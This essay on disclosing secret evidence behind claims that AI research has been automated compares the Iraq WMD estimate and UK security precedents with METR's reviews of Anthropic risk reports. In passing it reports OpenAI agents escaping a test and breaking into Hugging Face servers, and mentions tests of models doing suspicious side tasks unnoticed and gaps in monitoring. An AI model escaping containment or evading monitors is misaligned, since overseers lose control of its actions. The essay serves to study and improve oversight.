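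> We find that our AI research has crossed our published threshold. Our models are improving at least twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Scores on our internal benchmarks rose 2.2 times as fast as before, which is strong evidence of a speed-up but not of its cause. Usage logs show AI running most experiments from start to finish, which is moderate evidence that automation is the cause. [Passage removed to protect trade secrets: subjects of the experiments. It supports the finding.] Staff interviews are weak evidence for the same conclusion. The strongest evidence against the finding is that our computing budget grew sharply over the same period, which may explain much of the speed-up. [Passage removed to protect trade secrets: size of the budget. It weakens the finding.] Two of our nine assessors, including the only one who manages computing,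 think the extra computing is the main cause and that we have not crossed the threshold.

The summary covers everything on the list in fewer than 200 words, and a competitor would learn little from it. But readers can't tell how much the 2.2 would change if the company had chosen other benchmarks, and they have to take the words "strong" and "moderate" on trust. The most useful part is probably the rival explanation, because outsiders can investigate it, for instance by estimating the company's computing power from its data centres.

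If the company cut everything from "The strongest evidence against" onwards, the remaining sentences would still be true, but readers would no longer know that the person best placed to judge the cause of the speed-up had rejected the finding. American officials made cuts like this in 2002.

### The Iraq estimate and its public versions

In early October 2002, American intelligence agencies completed a classified joint assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, called a National Intelligence Estimate. They wrote it in about three weeks because senators wanted it before voting on war. On October 4 the CIA published an unclassified white paper on the same subject, and a week later Congress authorised the use of force.

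The white paper was a separate text, not a redacted copy of the estimate. Officials had begun it months earlier and later added the estimate's main judgements. Readers could compare the two only after the government declassified parts of the estimate in July 2003, after the invasion.

| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes in general | The agencies "judge" that Iraq has continued them | Iraq has continued them |
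| Chemical weapons | Little specific information; probably at least 100 tonnes, possibly as much as 500 | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
| Biological weapons | Iraq could deliver them by bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives | The same, potentially including against the US homeland |
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies think they are for enriching uranium; the Department of Energy thinks they probably are not | Most specialists think they are for enriching uranium; "some" think they are for conventional weapons |
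| Drones | Air Force intelligence doubts that their main purpose is to deliver chemical or biological weapons | No disagreement mentioned |

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the texts in its July 2004 report on prewar intelligence and concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public, and that the line about the homeland conveyed a threat inconsistent with the estimate. Dudding's description of a white paper without any dissents is slightly too strong, since the paper did mention that an unnamed "some" disagreed about the tubes. But the names mattered, because the Department of Energy employed the government's leading centrifuge experts and the Air Force knew most about drones. A reader who saw "most specialists" against "some" would naturally side with the majority, but might well have sided with the minority if told who they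 were.

The white paper also claimed that all intelligence experts agreed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. But the State Department's intelligence bureau had written in the estimate that Iraq's known activities did not make a compelling case for a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. The bureau did accept that Saddam Hussein wanted such weapons and was making at least a limited effort to acquire related capabilities, so the claim was defensible. Still, few readers would have guessed from it that the bureau had dissented.

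Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, pressed the CIA to declassify more of the estimate. On October 7 the CIA's director, George Tenet, sent a letter releasing a little more of it, including the judgement that Iraq seemed, for the time being, to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. Graham could ask for that passage only because he had read the estimate and knew the passage was there.

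On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the United Nations Security Council and said that "every statement I make today is backed up by sources". He and his staff had spent days at the CIA reviewing the claims, and the State Department's analysts had marked 38 items in a draft as weak or unsubstantiated. According to the Senate committee, the drafters removed or altered 28 of them. Powell acknowledged the dispute over the tubes, but he described the doubters as "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves", grouping American nuclear specialists with the Iraqis he was accusing.

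Most of the statements had sources. Powell cited four for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The main one was an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence had largely kept American officials from reaching and who later admitted to lying. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled another a fabricator. The Senate committee concluded that much of what the CIA had supplied or cleared for the speech was overstated, misleading or incorrect.

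Britain made a similar mistake. In September 2002, its government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons based on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which had privately described the intelligence as "sporadic and patchy" that March. Lord Butler's July 2004 review found that the dossier's judgements went to, but not beyond, the outer limits of the available intelligence, and that its wording might have led readers to think the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was. Butler called the loss of the committee's warnings a serious weakness. He also criticised the claim that Iraq could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes, because the dossier didn't explain that this was thought to refer to battlefield munitions. Some newspapers took it to mean missiles that could reach British bases in Cyprus.

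A summary can therefore mislead even though each sentence in it has a source. Line-by-line fact-checking can miss this because readers form an overall impression, which depends as much on proportion and omissions as on individual sentences. Before publishing, a declarant could give the public version to a few knowledgeable people who had not seen the evidence, ask them how likely they thought the finding was, and compare their answers with those of people who had read the full document. If the first group were much more certain, the summary would need rewriting.

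The Senate committee found that most of the estimate's main judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. A faithful summary would not have corrected them, but it would at least have given Congress and the public the agencies' own reasons for doubt.

### The gist as a floor

European and British courts have had to decide how little a government can tell someone about a secret case against them. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights heard the cases of foreign nationals whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. Each had a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who could read the secret evidence but generally couldn't discuss it with the detainee afterwards. The court held that detainees needed enough information to give their advocates effective instructions. An allegation that a man had attended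 a training camp at a stated place between stated dates could be enough, even without the evidence behind it, because he might have an alibi. General assertions were not enough if the decision rested solely or decisively on secret material. The court found for four of the applicants on this ground.

A few months later, in *AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords applied the rule to control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts without imprisoning them. The government had to disclose the gist of the allegations no matter how convincing the secret evidence was. But in *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the UK Supreme Court decided that an immigration officer suing over the loss of his security clearance had no automatic right to a gist, partly because his liberty was not at stake.

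The gist given to a detainee suggests that a summary of the evidence for a declaration should at least be specific enough for somebody to contradict it. "AI has transformed our research" fails this test because no particular fact would contradict it. "AI ran most of our pretraining experiments between March and June" passes because an employee or contractor who knew otherwise could object. The analogy works best when a government makes a declaration about a named foreign laboratory, because the laboratory, much like the detainee, is the subject of the claim and knows the facts.

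It works much less well when a company makes a declaration about itself. The detainee knows where he was, but the public doesn't know what happened inside the company. In court, a judge and a special advocate also read the secret evidence. A government that refuses to disclose the gist can lose its case, while a company that publishes only generalities loses at most some credibility.

The gist standard also requires too little. It is meant to let a person answer an accusation, so a summary must include the allegations but not the dissents or a fair account of how strong the evidence is. The Iraq white paper would easily have met this standard because it was full of specific allegations. Iraq answered them in December 2002 with a declaration of about 12,000 pages, which Washington dismissed.

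### What Anthropic takes out

Anthropic's redaction policy is more demanding than the gist in one respect, because Anthropic commits to marking every redaction in the public version of a risk report. It also aims to give a brief reason for each, though it warns that many reasons will be very general. It lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as possible grounds, and allows others.

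Anthropic tried this in October 2025 with a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the cuts were relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filtered its training data, how it trained its models, how successive models differed, and how its internal research was going. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers had some assurance that nothing had been cut elsewhere.

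METR also asked Anthropic to summarise its redacted explanation of how it had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between one model and the next. The final version then told readers that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train the newer model. Readers didn't get the number, but they learned that it existed and what it was relevant to. METR considered the redactions on this subject the only ones that mattered to its assessment, so a summary was most useful there.

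The stated reason for a redaction can be wrong. Anthropic made five redactions in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and explained each in a footnote. It attributed four to intellectual property, but METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that one of these contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have added the company's operational security as a reason. METR thought all five redactions were justified on balance, but that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The labelling errors are small, but only someone who had read the redacted text could have caught them.

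A more serious gap is that redaction marks show what a company removed from a document but not what it never included. Anthropic told METR privately that a test of how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. It also disclosed that an automated scan of its training environments had failed to run on 4% of them. The sabotage report included neither fact and had no marks to show they were missing. The public knows about them because METR put them in its review. Commenting on the August 2026 risk report, Zvi said the favourable verdict depended on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it", a condition that no system of redaction marks would let readers check.

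Anthropic has also removed entire items from its reports. The contents page of its February 2026 risk report lists one entry only as "Appendix redacted", so readers can't tell what the appendix was about. In the August report, the company removed an entire incident but included a criticism of that decision. The criticism came from an instance of its Mythos 5 model. Anthropic had given it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. As The Next Web reported, the model's review called the missing incident one of the most informative about alignment, meaning whether the models behave as intended. The review argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair, but the two points it wished it had addressed in more detail did not include the missing incident.

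The criticism was worth printing because readers now know that something important is missing and that a less drastic cut was possible. They would have learned far less from a blacked-out passage alone. But the reviewer was Anthropic's own model, the review took 24 minutes, and the company decided whether to publish it. Readers also still can't tell whether the incident would reassure or alarm them.

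The example most like the Iraq case concerns the speed of research. The public version of the August report said that AI had "not yet" sped up research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. The public wording is accurate but omits how close the company thought it was to two, which is what a reader most needs to know about a threshold. The usual reasons for secrecy don't seem to do much to justify the omission, since "just below two, and possibly above" would teach a rival hardly anything about how to train a model.

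When outside reviewers publish, readers also need to know what the company cut from the review. METR now opens its assessments with a redaction statement. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but had not cut anything. For the November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, where the company withheld most of the best evidence, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some cuts were hard to describe without revealing the information they protected.

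Marking redactions is sometimes not enough, so Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of some "significantly redacted" reports, meaning those where someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agreed with the conclusions. The requirement applies only if the report also covers a model that Anthropic has found to be over its threshold for automated AI research. It would not apply to a heavily redacted report concluding that the company was still just under the threshold. Outsiders would have at least as much reason to want that report reviewed, since staying under the threshold spares the company trouble.

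### What the law lets companies withhold

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) explains that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice all require developers to report on risks from models they use internally. But reporting to a regulator doesn't necessarily mean telling the public, and the rules largely leave open how much of that information must be made public.

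SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets companies redact the documents it requires them to publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A company must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law exempts those summaries from public records requests.

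The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, broadly allowed "appropriate redactions" to protect trade secrets, public safety and privacy, among other things. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced much of the text with provisions modelled on California's. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The European code is voluntary, but companies that sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office their full safety reports, redacted only where national security law requires it. They also agree to publish summaries where these are necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They can remove anything from the summaries that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code calls for high-level descriptions of the results, so the summaries are general by design, and it doesn't require companies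 to describe and justify each cut, as California does.

None of these rules expressly requires a public summary to include dissents or the strongest evidence against its conclusion. California's duty to explain redactions applies only to documents that the law requires, so a company that announced the automation of its research in a blog post could leave out anything without marking the gaps. The main constraint on such a post would be another part of SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. If every sentence in the post were true, a prosecutor would have to show that the post was misleading as a whole, and would probably need evidence that the company had kept secret.

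## Reviewers who are allowed to see the evidence

A reviewer with access is an outsider who sees the secret evidence with the declarant's permission, usually under a confidentiality agreement or a security clearance, and then reports on it in public. People who see the evidence but can't report on it publicly don't count. Senator Graham read the whole Iraq estimate in 2002, including the dissents, but he couldn't lawfully tell voters about them. The scientists who checked America's evidence of a Soviet atomic test in 1949 reported to officials, not to the public.

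A reviewer who sees the evidence can tell readers whether the redacted passages support or weaken a finding, and can notice omissions the declarant didn't mark. But an endorsement means little if the reviewer couldn't realistically have refused to give it, so the terms of the review matter about as much as the verdict.

### The terms of a review

The declarant usually chooses the reviewer, and this is a bigger problem when nobody knows how many reviewers it tried. In the earlier example, a reviewer who saw everything endorsed 90% of true findings and 20% of false ones, and an endorsement raised a reader's belief in a finding to 75%. Now suppose the company quietly hires three such reviewers, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes only a favourable report. Almost half of the false findings would get at least one endorsement, so a published endorsement should raise a reader's belief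 to only 58%. A company can avoid this suspicion by naming its reviewers before they start.

Reviewers' access has to include evidence that the declarant would rather not show. Reviewers rarely know at the outset which documents those are, so they need the right to ask for more. METR, for example, asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions during its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. When a company refuses a request, the reviewer should be able to say so. During METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this happened midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. Because this was disclosed, readers know that the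 check was never made.

A company that can veto publication can suppress an unfavourable review, so outsiders can infer nothing from the absence of a review unless they knew that one was under way. The power to redact is easier to defend because the company has secrets to protect, but it could also use that power to remove criticism. The best protection is to give the reviewer the right to disclose that the company cut something and whether the cut affected the conclusions.

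Whether a company pays its reviewer matters less than people tend to assume. Companies pay their financial auditors, though under rules that AI reviewers don't have. METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews, but it acknowledges on its website that they have given it access and tokens (the units in which companies sell the use of their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An unpaid reviewer in that position still has something to lose from a quarrel with those companies.

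Fear of losing access can also bias a reviewer. If it led the reviewer in the worked example to endorse 40% of false findings instead of 20%, an endorsement would raise belief only to 60%. Giving reviewers access for a fixed term would help, as would requiring the company to announce when it ends a reviewer's access and why.

### The review of Anthropic's February finding

METR's review of Anthropic's finding about Claude Opus 4.6 is the closest existing case to a review of a declaration that research has been automated, though the finding was negative. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was a very low risk of this model, or any of its less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It reasoned that the model was not close to automating AI research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and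 that AI research would provide an early warning of automation in other sciences.

By then Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that those tests could no longer rule anything out. The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, explains how the survey worked.

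The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model take actions and work through long tasks). The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 45%. Even if all 16 respondents had ticked it, the result would have been compatible with any probability below 50%, which is a very wide range for a claim of very low risk.

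Five of the 16 initially gave another answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify, and reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but pointed out that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic also followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk, so nobody would have found out if some of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction.

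The wording may have nudged people too. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, Anthropic's name for a higher level of safeguards, and its opening line described the survey to staff as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR regarded these problems and the small sample as minor faults. It was more worried that staff might be bad at this kind of judgement. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it.

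Anthropic's report claimed that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had in effect counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR in correspondence that this person "was clearly answering something different". The accurate result was that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one did not directly answer. The correction is small, but an outsider with only the risk report could not have made it.

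METR's deeper objection was that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher, for instance if models did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the overall direction. Even a perfect survey that ruled out full automation would therefore not have ruled out the danger that Anthropic was worried about.

METR agreed that the risk was very low mostly because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a key field. Anthropic had also privately shown METR examples of the model's mistakes and some measurements of the pace of progress, which helped but were not enough on their own. METR wrote in the summary of its original review that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the risk report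 had been its only evidence.

That distinction matters for a future declaration. In May, "METR agrees with Anthropic" and "METR finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate" would both have been true headlines. METR could also point to months of uneventful public use of Opus 4.6, which had been available since February. For an unreleased model such as Model 2, METR would not have had that evidence and would have depended much more on what the company chose to show.

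### Two versions of one review

METR received Anthropic's private supplement on March 6. It sent the company a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, then shared two finished versions on April 27. The original version assessed the risk report as it then stood, while the updated one assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections.

| | Original review | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
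| The missing answer | A significant issue: Anthropic had miscounted it | Removed, because METR expected a correction |
| "Modest" improvements | A minor issue: the survey used the word and the risk report left it out | Removed, for the same reason |
| Presentation of the evidence | One significant issue | No issues |
| Strength of the evidence | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Conclusion that the risk is very low | Agrees | Agrees |

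Leaving out "modest" made the result sound stronger than it was, because staff who doubted that modest improvements would be enough might have answered differently about large ones.

METR published both versions, with an appendix on the differences, and recommends the original to readers. This was sensible because reviewers want the declarant to fix its mistakes, but if they report only on the corrected text, the public never learns how careless the first one was. The comparison also shows how little the corrections achieved. Anthropic could fix its description of the survey by editing a few sentences, but fixing the survey itself would require running another one. METR suggested adding an answer such as "less than 1%", asking more people and using neutral wording.

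The terms were weaker than the review's tone might suggest. Anthropic could redact sensitive material, though METR could disclose that it had done so, and Anthropic could also veto publication. It did neither. Throughout the process, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared.

### How the terms have changed

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, also published in May, had better terms in some respects. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information it could disclose. METR then wrote a public report. The companies received a draft as a courtesy a week before publication but had no right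 to approve it.

Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, at any point before it approved the disclosure of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. They also can't assume the four companies that stayed are typical, since a company with worse results would have had more reason to leave. Companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR noted these changes only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

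METR was candid about how the arrangement affected its behaviour. It depends on good relationships with companies, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Most reviewers would probably do the same, but few would admit it. Because METR disclosed this, readers can adjust for it.

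By October METR was reviewing Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version and described their review of its misalignment section as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was indeed low, though mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They did not think the report came close to confidently ruling out misalignment.

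The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these lowered METR's opinion of how well the company monitored its models. Readers still don't know what the examples were, but they know that the public report made Anthropic's monitoring look better than the full report did. Without METR's review, neither the public nor Anthropic's rivals would have known this.

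The assessment that METR published on November 5 went much further. METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and examined internal data on computing, staffing and unreleased models. Lorica notes that METR still didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

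| Review | What METR saw | The company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| February finding (May) | A private supplement and answers to questions | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| *Frontier Risk Report* (May) | Internal models and private information from four companies | Could redact, or leave silently; no approval of the final report |
| Misalignment section (October) | The internal risk report only | Could redact or veto; did neither |
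| Research speed (November) | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact; cut most of the best evidence |

In this case, openness fell as reviewers' access grew, probably because a company that shows a reviewer more has more to lose if the reviewer describes it. Bot Mutiny reports that, after the November redactions, METR admitted the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

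Even so, METR was willing to embarrass Anthropic, and its access changed what outsiders knew about the company's claim that its research was not yet going twice as fast. Brinsa recounts that METR used figures from the private version of the August report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

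Some readers found the result persuasive despite the redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that the report had led many people to expect faster progress. He took METR to be implying that it had a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but readers who assume that unseen evidence strengthens a reviewer's case can end up more confident than the reviewer is. METR itself warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz also endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give legislators the full evidence without relying on the company's goodwill.

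### Is METR independent enough?

In October Anthropic moved from occasional reviews to a standing arrangement. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic gave the team's six members hardware and office space, and they can use internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

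Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, who works for the government, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. He also traces $10 million of its recent funding to a RAND programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

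Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part, apart from receiving free tokens. The operational part is harder to meet, because a group that studies the most advanced models can't do much without access to them. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team was discussing a job at Anthropic, and received an offer but declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict check that person's work.

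METR's record is evidence against the harshest version of Gyges's case. A captive reviewer would be unlikely to have called the February evidence inadequate, or to have disputed in November whether the company was below its threshold. But these criticisms did Anthropic little harm, and outsiders can't see which criticisms METR decided not to make. Gyges's point that access can be revoked is the most serious, because revocation would matter most if a reviewer had found something that would force the company to stop work.

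### When employees talk to reviewers

Formal access gives reviewers documents and scheduled interviews, but they also learn from ordinary conversation. For example, an engineer might mention that a team reran a test after an inconvenient score, and the reviewer would then know what to ask for. A company can stop these conversations without changing its agreement with the reviewer.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both sides. OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust. Without going into detail, it said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

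Korbak said he was told he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems could still be monitored, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had been careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers feared that what colleagues heard about the dismissals had made them less willing to disagree openly about safety.

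Outsiders can't check OpenAI's finding of misconduct either. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to a reviewer can still share something the rules forbid. But other employees could become more cautious without knowing who was right. If they can't tell what they're allowed to share, the safe choice is to tell the reviewer as little as possible, which would make a later endorsement weaker evidence.

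A company could reduce the problem by writing down what staff may tell a reviewer and protecting anyone who stays within those limits. The simplest rule would let employees discuss anything relevant with reviewers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. The company would then protect its secrets by controlling what the reviewers publish.

### Special advocates

Governments have more experience than AI companies in showing secret evidence to selected outsiders, and Britain has tried several ways of doing it. The special advocates used in the detention cases date from 1997, when Parliament introduced them for immigration cases involving national security. It later extended their use to other hearings, including civil claims under the Justice and Security Act 2013.

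Special advocates see the closed material the government relies on, along with material that might help the other side. They can press for more disclosure and cross-examine witnesses in the closed hearing. They publish nothing, but the court issues an open judgment and often a closed one that only the government, the advocates and the judges can read.

A reviewer whose job is to attack the evidence can expose errors that an impartial reader would miss. In 2006 a special advocate who happened to be working on two immigration cases noticed that the government's secret evidence about a false passport in one contradicted its evidence in the other. But the advocates have been among the system's strongest critics. Ian Macdonald resigned in 2004 because he thought his role gave false legitimacy to indefinite detention. When the government proposed extending closed hearings in 2011, most serving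 special advocates signed a response calling such hearings inherently unfair. One of their main complaints was that they were barred from discussing the case with the person they represented, who might have an innocent explanation.

Reviewers of AI companies can face a milder version of this. In the May review, Anthropic showed the private supplement to a small team within METR, whose members could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. If reviewers can question only the company making the declaration, its explanations will tend to go unchallenged. Giving a few outside specialists access under the same confidentiality terms would be an easy improvement.

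### The Huawei centre

The nearest precedent for examining a company's technical secrets is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which opened in Banbury, England, in 2010. Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, owned and paid for it. Its staff held British security clearances and examined the source code of Huawei products used in British networks.

In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded by setting up an oversight board, chaired by a senior official from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and later by the head of its National Cyber Security Centre. Huawei had seats on the board, but so did government departments and British telecoms companies. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year.

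The board published annual reports with technical detail but no source code. In 2018 it warned that the centre could not confirm that the code it examined matched the code running in British networks. In 2019 it criticised Huawei's engineering in general and offered only limited assurance that the risks were manageable. It reported, for example, that one product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of the same encryption software, a detail that revealed a lot about Huawei's standards without helping its competitors.

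A mismatch like the one between examined code and running code could also arise in AI research. A company could show a reviewer impressive logs from one model or one team, and the reviewer would need a way to check that the logs represented the company's research as a whole.

Critics were not satisfied, although the board had published bad news about the company that was paying for its work. American officials kept pressing for a ban, and British opponents of Huawei cited the board's reports to support one. In July 2020 Britain ordered telecoms companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The stated reason was that new American sanctions would change Huawei's supply of chips and make its products harder to assess. Many critics had also worried about what the Chinese government might one day compel Huawei to do, which nobody could determine by inspecting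 code.

### Anderson's review of bulk powers

In 2016 Parliament was considering a bill that would let intelligence agencies intercept communications, obtain records about them, hack equipment and hold personal data, all in bulk, which meant collecting information about many people who were not suspects. The Labour opposition wanted an independent review of whether the agencies needed these powers. The government gave the job to David Anderson, a barrister who already reviewed terrorism laws. A year earlier, he had called the existing surveillance law undemocratic and unnecessary.

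Anderson's small team had high security clearances and included a technical expert, a former police investigator and a barrister with experience as a special advocate. The agencies showed them internal documents and about 60 case studies, and the team questioned officials about whether other methods would have worked as well. His public report that August described many of the cases in general terms. He found a proven operational case for three of the four powers and a distinct but not yet proven case for bulk hacking.

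Labour supported the bill, which became law in November, so the review satisfied the critics whose votes mattered most. The civil liberties group Liberty complained that the review had been rushed and was not impartial. Part of the disagreement was about scope. Anderson was asked to judge whether the powers were useful, not whether they were a proportionate intrusion on privacy, so somebody could accept all his findings and still oppose the bill. Similarly, a reviewer might confirm that AI had doubled the speed of a company's research without settling what anyone should do about it.

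Anderson had criticised surveillance law in the past, which also made his support more informative than the same support from a former intelligence chief would have been. Anyone who declares that AI research has been automated and wants sceptics to believe a review of the evidence should probably choose a reviewer those sceptics already respect, even at the risk of a worse verdict.

### Trusting the reviewer instead

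A sceptic might reply that people who didn't trust Anthropic now have to trust METR, and that they are no better off if METR's evidence is secret too.

This is too pessimistic, because a reviewer may have much less to gain from a false finding than the declarant, and readers may be able to judge the reviewer by its record in other cases. But the objection does apply to a single reviewer whom the declarant chose and can dismiss. The best answer is to use several reviewers with opposed interests. If an investor who had bet against a company and a campaigner who thought it was hiding dangerous progress both examined the evidence and agreed on how much of the research AI was doing, a reader who doubted them would have to explain how both had been fooled or bribed.

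Microsoft and OpenAI came close to setting up something of the kind. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can match people at most valuable work. Such a declaration would let OpenAI stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, so each company had an interest in a panel that the other could not control. In April 2026 they changed the agreement so that the payments continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, which removed the panel's main purpose. The companies don't appear to have named any members, and there is no public sign that the panel ever met. Because the public was not a party to the deal, the two companies could bargain the check away without its consent.

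Extra reviewers help less if they all rely on the same measurements. Suppose three reviewers, each as good as the one in the worked example, see everything and endorse a finding. If their mistakes are independent, belief in the finding rises to 98%. But suppose one false finding in ten rests on company data that are wrong in a way no reviewer could detect. Each reviewer's overall error rate can still be 20%, but three endorsements now raise belief only to 83%, not far above the 75% from one reviewer. It would be better for at least one of them to collect some data independently, for example by choosing which work records to sample or rerunning a test.

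Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Several reviewers are better than one, but Anthropic chose them all. A regulator, a critic or an allied government could nominate one of them instead. Even a rival could nominate an outside expert, on terms similar to those of the "clean teams" that companies sometimes use when negotiating a merger. These are small groups who see both sides' commercial secrets and pass on only their conclusions.

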